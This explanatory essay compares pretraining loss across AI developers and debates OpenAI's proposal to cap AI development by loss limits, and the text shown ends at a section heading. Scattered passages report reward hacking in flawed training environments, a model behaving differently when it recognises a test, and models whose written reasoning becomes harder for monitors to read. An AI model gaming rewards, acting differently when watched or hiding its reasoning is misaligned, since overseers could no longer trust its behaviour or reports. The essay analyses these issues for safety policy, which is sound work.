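# Why pretraining loss cannot be compared directly across AI developers, tokenizers and training data

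## What pretraining loss measures and why forecasters want it

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text, with a lower number meaning better prediction. Developers compute it after training the model on a very large body of text but before training it to act as an assistant. The leading AI companies rarely publish their losses, but two did in late 2026. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5, and on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's figures.

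*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the exchange by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Although Claude's loss is less than a third of GPT's, the two figures can't be used to judge which model is better, because OpenAI scored its models on text from its own private codebase, which Anthropic does not have. On Anthropic's own composite of benchmark scores, the two models are only three points apart, at 179.4 for Claude and 176.4 for GPT. Even that gap may overstate Claude's lead, since Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the public ones.

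### Tokens, base models and held-out text

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole short words but sometimes fragments of long words or runs of spaces in computer code. The tokenizer is the fixed rule that cuts text into tokens. Each developer picks its own tokenizer before training starts and may pick a new one for a later generation of models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

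During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give slightly more probability to the token that did come next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model can continue a piece of text, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, because some web pages continue that way.

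Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It consists chiefly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earns rewards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Developers measure pretraining loss before post-training begins, so it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out.

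Loss has to be measured on text that is new to the model. A model that has already trained on a document can partly reproduce it, so its loss on that document will be too low. Developers therefore set aside some text, called held-out text or test text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI scored 13 base models on a fixed set of held-out text drawn from its own code. Private code is useful for this because it is much less likely than a web page to have ended up in the training data.

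### How to compute the loss

Pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability that the base model gives to each token of the test text:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p(token t | earlier tokens) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position t, given all the tokens before it. The sum runs over all T positions, and ln is the natural logarithm.

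Take the sentence "Rain fell all night", and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Text before it | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | (nothing) | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| fell | Rain | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| all | Rain fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| night | Rain fell all | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 8.52. Dividing by four gives a loss of 2.13.

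Because of the logarithm, unlikely tokens add much more to the loss than likely ones. "Night", to which the model gave a probability of one half, adds 0.69 to the total, while "Rain", at one in fifty, adds almost 4. A token given zero probability would make the loss infinite. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite loss on ordinary text however capable it is otherwise.

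Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is e^2.13, or about 8.4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among 8.4 equally likely tokens. OpenAI labels its chart "log-perplexity", which is the same as the loss because the logarithm undoes the exponential. If OpenAI's 0.761 is an average per token, as Raschka reads the chart, it corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1. Code is far more predictable than a sentence about the weather, so its perplexity should be lower.

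A small difference in loss can reflect a large improvement on the tokens that are hard to predict. A drop of 0.01 means that the model gives the correct token about 1% more probability, on a geometric average. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below Astra's, so it gives the correct token about 3% more. Much of any program is closing brackets and repeated variable names, which both models predict almost perfectly, and these tokens dilute the average. If only one token in ten were hard, and the whole improvement fell on those, the November model would give the hard tokens about a third more probability.

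Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor. If the model assigns a token probability p, a good coding scheme uses about −log₂ p bits to encode it, so likely tokens get shorter codes than unlikely ones. The length of the compressed file is the sum in the loss formula, converted to bits (about 12.3 for the sentence above), so a model that predicts the text better also compresses it more.

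### From compute to loss to ability

Forecasters want to know what future models will be able to do. They can make reasonable guesses about how many chips a company will own in two years, and so about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is much harder to predict from compute whether a model could, for example, run a research project. A common approach is to estimate the model's loss from its compute, then estimate its abilities from its loss.

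The step from compute to loss rests on a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs of different sizes. One widely used form, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are positive constants estimated by the fit. A/N^α is the loss from the model being too small, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss from having too little data, and it shrinks as D grows. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. For example, a sentence that begins "Rain fell all" could end with "night" or "day", and no model of any size can be certain which. The compute needed for training grows roughly with N times D.

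The formula is useful because a developer can fit it on small, cheap runs and then predict the loss of a run that it can afford only once. But the constants hold only for one training recipe, one tokenizer and one test text. A developer that finds a better recipe gets a lower loss from the same compute, and an outsider still using the old constants will miss the improvement.

Relating loss to ability requires a measure of ability, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which nearly every new model scores close to the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. To address this, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. The method comes from educational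 testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different tests. Where several models have been tested on the same benchmarks, Epoch AI uses the overlap to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses that scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations.

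The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at its medium setting at 150, and these two points determine every other score. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, with a 90% interval of roughly 159 to 166. These scores can't be compared with those from Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, on which Fable 5 scores almost 170.

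A forecaster who has losses and ECI scores for the same models can fit a line through them. Ivanov did this for 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, and post-training taught them to work through a problem before answering. Ivanov ran the base models on the same texts, corrected for their different tokenizers, and predicted each finished model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, which is good for so simple a formula, but the sample is small, and the formula also needed the release date to stand in for whatever had improved outside pretraining.

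Some forecasters predict capabilities through an intermediate measure other than loss, or without one. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for predicting how well models perform as agents. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either a common factor extracted from many benchmarks or a rating based on human preferences. Both measures require a model that people can already test on tasks, whereas loss is available before post-training begins. Kaplan has reservations about using loss to set limits, but calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be.

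Loss also changes more smoothly than a benchmark score. A typical benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, so a model that goes from giving the correct answer a 1% chance to giving it a 20% chance may gain no points, and its successor may then gain many at once. Loss falls as that probability rises. Benchmark scores also stop at 100%, while a scaling law has loss approach its floor, the irreducible loss, ever more slowly, so a better model should still have a lower loss. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

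A smooth measure can still fail to capture large gains in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and is plainly far stronger. Most of that progress came from post-training. A forecaster who fitted ability to loss in 2023 and relied on that fit would have missed nearly all of it.

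### What two losses must have in common

Mowshowitz also warns that tokenizers, training methods and datasets all change the score. Some of the resulting differences in score reflect real differences between models, and some come only from how the developer measured the loss. To remove the second kind, developers have to measure loss in the same unit, on the same test text, at the same stage of training and with the same context length.

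The unit is the easiest to overlook, because "per token" sounds like a fixed unit but the length of a token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose that another tokenizer treats "all night" as a single token, and that the model gives the whole sentence the same probability as before. The total is still 8.52, but it is now divided by three tokens instead of four, so the loss rises from 2.13 to 2.84 even though the model predicts the sentence equally well. Stating the loss per byte of text removes this effect of token length.

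Loss depends on the test text because some text is easier to predict, whatever the model. A loss on source code therefore cannot be compared directly with a loss on novels. A fair comparison of two models also requires text that is equally new to both, which is difficult to check when neither developer publishes its training data.

A base model's loss should be compared only with another base model's, because post-training shifts probability towards answers that earn rewards and often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The timing of the measurement within pretraining also matters. Developers usually make progressively smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, and the loss drops noticeably during this phase, so a model measured just before it will look weaker than the same model measured afterwards.

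Context length is the amount of earlier text the model can use for each prediction. In the example, the model predicted "Rain" with no earlier text. If a paragraph about a storm came before the sentence, the probability of "Rain" might rise from 0.02 to 0.20, which alone would lower the loss on those four tokens from 2.13 to 1.55. The effect can be large in code, because the definition that makes a line predictable may be thousands of lines above it.

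## The case for loss as a shared measure across developers

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and build shared safety standards on it. The post gives OpenAI's own losses as a first step. Pachocki acknowledges that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures justifies it.

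### The figures OpenAI published

The table lists the main losses, all measured on the same held-out OpenAI code. Most come from 机器之心's reporting, and those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are approximate. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the losses are per token.

| Base model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
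|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely changed for almost three years, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. About half of the total drop from 0.99 to 0.732 came after GPT-5.5, which according to Mowshowitz scored similarly to GPT-4.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

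The November model could compress the test code into about 74% of the space GPT-3.5 would need. This figure assumes that OpenAI corrected for the tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o, and some readers of the chart doubt that it did.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. This makes each loss less certain, because other files might have been easier or harder to predict. The differences between models should depend less on the choice of files, since every model predicted the same ones and an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. But a small sample of one company's code can still be unrepresentative, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

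Anyone who has used the released models can match abilities to points on the loss curve, but only in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The ability to complete tasks without first writing out the reasoning does seem to follow loss quite closely. OpenAI found that models can do this for more tasks as loss falls. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and concludes that lower loss makes models harder to monitor, because monitors often rely on the written reasoning. If that is right, loss is informative about safety as well as general ability.

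### Why compression should track ability

Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from a relatively simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of text. In this view, the separate techniques for each skill, which can make AI development look like ordinary software development, mostly harness that intelligence. To know how fast AI is advancing, one should therefore look at how fast the compressors are improving.

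Predicting text well requires intelligence. For example, if a file of code contains the comment "return the median of the list", a model that has learned only the grammar of the programming language can predict the brackets and indentation in the lines that follow. To predict the rest, a model needs to have learned that finding a median involves sorting the numbers, and that a list of even length has two middle values to average. As models improve, they run out of easy patterns to learn, so further drops in loss have to come increasingly from tokens that require this kind of understanding.

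The same reasoning explains how one number could cover many abilities. A large and varied text contains arithmetic, legal argument, chemistry and accounts of what people want, and a model that is bad at any of these will predict those passages badly. A benchmark covers only what its designers thought to include. According to 机器之心, one of Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss is early warning, since an unusually large drop may signal new abilities that nobody has yet tested for. The drop doesn't identify those abilities, but it gives the developer a reason to look for them before release.

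Pachocki also expects loss to saturate less easily than benchmarks do. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI's researchers had a related complaint when they trained GPT-4.5: the enormous amounts of web text used in training often include benchmark questions or close variants of them, so a rising score might reflect memorisation. The team therefore prioritised loss on internal text, including OpenAI's main code repository, which it deliberately kept out of the training data.

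The last part of the argument is that loss is available before reinforcement learning begins, so a company can stop before it has built the system it is worried about. By the time it can test a finished model as an agent, it may already be using that model for its own research.

The argument is most persuasive for base models. Raschka notes that loss still correlates well with perceived real-world performance, but the long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is hard to reconcile with any claim that loss captures all of a finished model's ability. Pachocki's claim can still hold if post-training mostly draws out abilities learned in pretraining. A base model's loss would then indicate how much ability there is to draw out, even if developers took years to learn how to do it.

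### From a measure to a limit

Pachocki wants the measure in order to slow AI development when necessary. In an essay quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

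*Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. If the limit were 0.70 on a common test, a company whose scaling law predicted 0.68 for its next model would have to make the run smaller or postpone it until the milestone was met. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki does not specify who would decide whether a company had complied.

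The obvious alternative to limiting loss is to limit training compute, which is easier to define. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models, though most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. If two companies use the same compute and one has a better training recipe, its model will be stronger. A compute limit would treat the two models alike, while loss would reflect the difference. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan has reservations about a limit on loss but agrees that loss reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does.

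Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. His argument for it is mainly about coordination. The AI companies had already promised in the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices, and Altman thinks discussing perplexity could help them do so. Ajeya Cotra of METR argued more generally that perplexity is "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible pacing schemes. On this view, developers should publish their losses even if they never adopt Pachocki's limits. Cotra hoped other companies would follow OpenAI, and Anthropic did so less than two weeks later.

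Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also support the proposal, though they think other ways of pacing would be better. They worry, among other things, that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place and could apply them all at once if it was lifted. They still think even a temporary limit would probably provide useful extra time.

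Pachocki's post itself names four difficulties. Losses are hard to compare across developers, they don't correspond to evaluations that a company could act on, they don't reflect advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows the irreducible loss, or floor. Without knowing the floor, it is hard to judge the size of an improvement. The step from Astra at 0.761 to the November model at 0.732 would have covered almost half of the remaining distance if the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.70, but about 8% if it were 0.40. A limit can work without a known floor, but developers setting one would not know how much room for improvement they were leaving.

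### Evidence from earlier models

Two years before OpenAI published its figures, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the link between compression and ability on much weaker models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They scored about 30 public base models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. They then measured how well each model compressed recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers.

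"Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly" measured compression in bits per character, which, like bits per byte, does not depend on how long a tokenizer's tokens are. The models' average benchmark scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against their average bits per character. The Pearson correlation was around −0.95 in each of the three areas tested (knowledge and commonsense, coding, and mathematical reasoning), where −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a downward-sloping line.

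Correlations for single benchmarks were somewhat weaker. They were −0.951 for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, −0.890 for MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, and −0.881 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Squaring these figures shows that a straight line accounts for 78% to 90% of the variation in scores. The MMLU correlation was weaker partly because compression was measured on web pages. When Huang and colleagues measured it on textbooks instead, the correlation strengthened to −0.930. For the coding benchmarks, every correlation was −0.9 or stronger.

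This is the best precedent for what Pachocki proposes, because the models came from different developers and had different tokenizers, training data and sizes. The researchers used the same test text, unit and amount of context for every model, and tested only base models. But the models covered a wide range of ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A line can fit 30 models well and still rank two similar ones in the wrong order, and comparisons between the leading companies are usually between similar models.

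OpenAI's test text consists of code, so a later study, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), is also relevant. It objects that earlier work treated code as just another kind of language, although code has strict syntax and explicitly defined abstractions. It finds a logarithmic relationship between compression and coding ability, and suggests that the straight line found earlier was a short stretch of this curve. On this account, models that compress better are still better at coding, so the ranking does not change. But a drop of 0.03 would correspond to different gains in ability at different points on the curve, which matters when setting a limit.

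Du and colleagues (2024) asked whether particular abilities appear at particular losses. They trained their own models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. The models shared a tokenizer, a data mixture and a basic architecture, but differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. When a small model trained on more text reached the same loss as a larger model trained on less, the two performed about equally well. Loss therefore predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training text.

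On some tasks, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold was the same for all of these tasks, and it remained when Du and colleagues used scoring rules that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain it. This supports using loss to set a limit, because it suggests that a level of loss can mark the point where a group of abilities begins to emerge.

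The threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to other developers' models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code, far below 2.2, but that was measured with a different tokenizer and on much more predictable text. Du and colleagues found a similar relationship between loss and performance in two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but using each family's own losses. They caution that losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable, and suggest scoring all models on one public text with a correction for their different vocabularies.

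### What would make the numbers comparable

Supporters of a shared measure must assume that the obstacles to comparison are mostly measurement problems, which a standard unit and a shared text would remove. A standard unit seems easier to adopt than a shared text, since each developer could report its loss in bits per byte, much as Huang and colleagues used bits per character.

Larsen and colleagues think that a reasonable third party could fairly easily put together a dataset for evaluating all the leading companies. The dataset would have to be new to every model, so the third party could not publish it, because the next generation of models might train on it. The third party also could not download the leading companies' base models and score them itself, as Ivanov did with open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar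 to an employee's, who could bring the dataset into each company and run the test there. Someone would still have to decide how much of the dataset should be code and how much ordinary prose.

Supporters also have to assume that if two developers train on very different data and their base models both score 0.60 bits per byte on the same unseen text, those models are about equally capable, or at least about equally good starting points for post-training. Otherwise, a common limit would not restrain both developers equally. Huang and colleagues' results make this assumption plausible across a broad range of models, but Du and colleagues can't settle it with their experiments, because they trained all their models on the same data mixture.

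## The case that only trends within one developer can be read

Kaplan accepts much of Pachocki's case. In the December 4 post, Kaplan calls OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution, publishes Anthropic's own losses in return, and says that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) without human oversight. But Kaplan does not think anyone can rank the two companies by their losses, and also has doubts about using loss as a limit.

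### Anthropic's loss curve

The table gives the values that 机器之心 reports from Anthropic's chart.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
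| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The last model is the most capable one that Anthropic uses internally. It scores 186.3 on the AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

Every loss in the table is far below every loss that OpenAI has published. Claude 1, released in March 2023, has less than half the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model from November 2026 (0.313 against 0.732). Nobody believes that Claude 1 is the better model, so the gap must come largely from how the two companies measure loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company uses its own data and units. Each company tests on its own set of code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese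 news report on the post.

Different units alone could produce a gap this large. If Anthropic measured loss per byte and OpenAI per token, and OpenAI's tokens averaged 3.2 bytes, Astra's loss of 0.761 per token would be about 0.238 per byte, almost the same as Fable 5.2's 0.237. This match would not show that the models are equally good, because they would still have predicted different code.

### What the shape of a curve can show

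Kaplan's position is that the two curves can be compared by shape but not by height. Suppose one test gives a model a loss of L, and another gives the same model aL + b. The factor a could come from a different unit, and the constant b from text that is less predictable for every model. Every slope is a times as steep on the second test, but the ratio between two slopes on the same curve stays the same, and so does the date at which the curve bends.

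So it makes more sense to ask when each company's progress sped up, and by what factor, than to compare yearly drops in loss, which depend on the unit. Percentage drops don't depend on the unit, but they do depend on how much of the loss is irreducible. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 26% since GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's by 28% since Claude 1, but if much more of the loss on OpenAI's test were irreducible, the 26% would be the greater achievement.

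Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's rate of decline only roughly doubled, from about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview to about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the internal model of November 2026.

Even the doubling depends on including Anthropic's internal model. The METR fit left out OpenAI's internal model, and if we leave out Anthropic's too, its rate after April 2026 is at most about 0.031 a year, or one and a half times the earlier rate. These are calculations from endpoints, so a single unusual model could change them, but they fit poorly with 机器之心's description of a curve that turned sharply downwards in 2026. Comparing the shapes of the curves suggests that OpenAI's pretraining sped up more than Anthropic's, but it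 can't show which company was ahead at the time.

A trend within one developer can also be read only if the developer kept its test fixed, as OpenAI did. If a developer replaced its test files every year to keep them out of the training data, an easier batch would look like progress.

A trend within one developer can be read only if the unit of loss also stays the same. OpenAI's unit changed with GPT-4o's new tokenizer, unless the chart corrects for it. If the new tokens were 5% longer on the test code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would be about 0.861 per old token. A real improvement of about 0.05 over GPT-4 would then look like almost none on the chart, and part of the long flat stretch would be an artifact of the new tokenizer. The bend in early 2026 could be an artifact of this kind only if OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

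The relation aL + b is an idealisation. A company that adds more code to its data mixture will improve faster on code than on prose, so its curve would have a different shape on a different test. Coming from one developer therefore doesn't guarantee that models are comparable. OpenAI's 13 models don't all share a tokenizer and a similar recipe, so they aren't strictly one model family.

### Three drawbacks of a limit on loss

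Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's o3 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but is more capable by Anthropic's index, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Faisal quotes a description of loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A base model with a low loss is likely to be at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may become just as capable after enough post-training. A safety limit needs the upper bound, because it is meant to keep models from becoming more capable than people can control.

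Even within one company, OpenAI, the relationship between loss and ability changed in two periods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Progress on METR's separate measure, based on how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time and did not start to fall quickly until February 2026, so anyone who watched only the loss would have noticed the acceleration almost two years late. When the loss did fall quickly, METR found no comparable jump in the ECI, according to 机器之心.

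Loss is also easy to distort, because some choices in training and in how a developer formats the test text raise the measured loss without making the finished model weaker. If two training methods produced equally good models, a developer close to the limit would have a reason to choose the one with the worse loss, and doing so wouldn't be cheating. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target.

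A worse loss costs the developer almost nothing, since customers do not pay for a low one. Making a model look weaker on benchmarks is harder because, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport its scores, and auditors can detect misreporting more easily.

This objection is much stronger against a limit than against publication. A company that only publishes its losses has no reason to make them look worse, and may want them to look better. Under a limit, distortion would affect trends within one company as well as comparisons between companies. If a company's curve flattened on the day the limit took effect, outsiders would not know whether the company had slowed down or changed its recipe. An independent evaluator could control the test format but not the company's training choices.

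The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much harder afterwards. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, and offers some early evidence from four Claude models that went through post-training together. Those with larger and stronger base models did better in automated audits for misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better.

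This comparison is weak support for the claim. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. The comparison is also between stronger and weaker base models, whereas the claim is about the effect of a developer applying more reinforcement learning. A direct test would take one base model and vary the amount of reinforcement learning.

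Anthropic's experience with faulty training tasks is more relevant. The company has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with a rule for rewarding success. If the rule is flawed, training can reinforce behaviour that earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on the post, says that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. More intense training would give such flaws more influence. It is hard to say how much more because, according to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), discussion of why traits spread during reinforcement learning still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. The paper proposes a way to measure the training pressures responsible.

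Lowering the loss carries a risk too, because it may make models harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this, and 机器之心 adds that OpenAI has reported some loss of legibility in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve along with pretraining. That is plausible, but a better monitor still can't read reasoning that the other model never writes down. Kaplan judges that restricting only pretraining would be riskier, but nobody has measured the two risks on the same scale.

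### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things: the general ability of finished models (using an index such as the ECI), how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how far humans remain involved. A developer could then no longer satisfy the rules by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the gains would appear in the finished model's scores.

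These measures could also work with a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under his proposal, a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait a set number of days before using it for research on AI capabilities, which would leave time to test it. Pachocki's limit would apply earlier.

The public can't test the most capable models, which are internal, so Kaplan also relies on embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measures. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI that works towards a similar arrangement.

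METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what the public could expect to learn from such an assessment. It reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but still have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence shows.

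Kaplan's proposal does not rule out a common loss test run by such evaluators, and Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage. The two companies disagree more about how much should depend on losses than about whether to collect them.

### Publishing losses anyway, or dropping them

Four days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz wrote that perplexity misses "at least half the picture" because it covers only pretraining. He argued that all the leading developers should publish their figures anyway, ideally in a comparable form. He thought it would be fine if the numbers were not comparable at first, because the trend within each model family matters most at that stage.

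Mowshowitz also called on Anthropic to publish its losses or explain why loss is a poor measure. He complained that the company preferred capability evaluations but named no concrete alternative. Kaplan's post addresses most of this, since it includes the losses, the objections to using loss as a measure, and a named index.

There is a good case for publishing the curves anyway. Outsiders learned from OpenAI's curve that pretraining began to contribute to the company's progress again with GPT-5.3, which they could not have learned from a ranking. A sharp bend in any company's curve would be a reason to ask what had changed there. But separate curves can't be used to set a common limit for all companies. A limit of 0.70 would have ruled out Claude 1, yet no OpenAI model so far would have reached it. Each company would need its own limit, and someone would have to decide which points on the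 different curves were equivalent.

Andrew O'Shei, who writes about AI engineering, would not use loss for this purpose at all. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026), he welcomes the published curves but argues that a threshold should rest on tests in isolated environments of whether a model completes tasks, stays within the access it has, and behaves safely. No one can tell from perplexity what an agent will do when it receives an API key, a credential that lets software use an outside service.

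That is true, and no limit on loss could replace such tests. But the tests have weaknesses that loss largely avoids. They require a finished model, which may behave better because it recognises the test, as Kaplan suspects of Fable 5.2. Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

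Combining benchmarks into an index delays this problem, but the score then depends on who chose the benchmarks. According to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built the AECI using data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The public and internal results overlap too little for AECI scores to be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

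For the older models GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, the AECI scores are within about two and a half points of those Epoch AI had published by the end of 2025. For Fable 5, the gap is about eight points. Uncertainty or different test settings may explain some of that gap, but it is larger than the 4.7 AECI points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A limit based on an index would therefore also need a common test that no single company controlled.

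### Where the two sides part

Four questions decide how much a comparison between developers can show:

- If developers state their losses per byte, does the effect of the tokenizer disappear, or does some of it remain?
- Would the same models come out in the same order on a different test text?
- If two developers train on different data and reach the same loss on the same text, are their base models equally capable?
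- How much ability can post-training add at a given loss, and does it add a similar amount for every developer?

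## Whether a change of units removes the effect of the tokenizer

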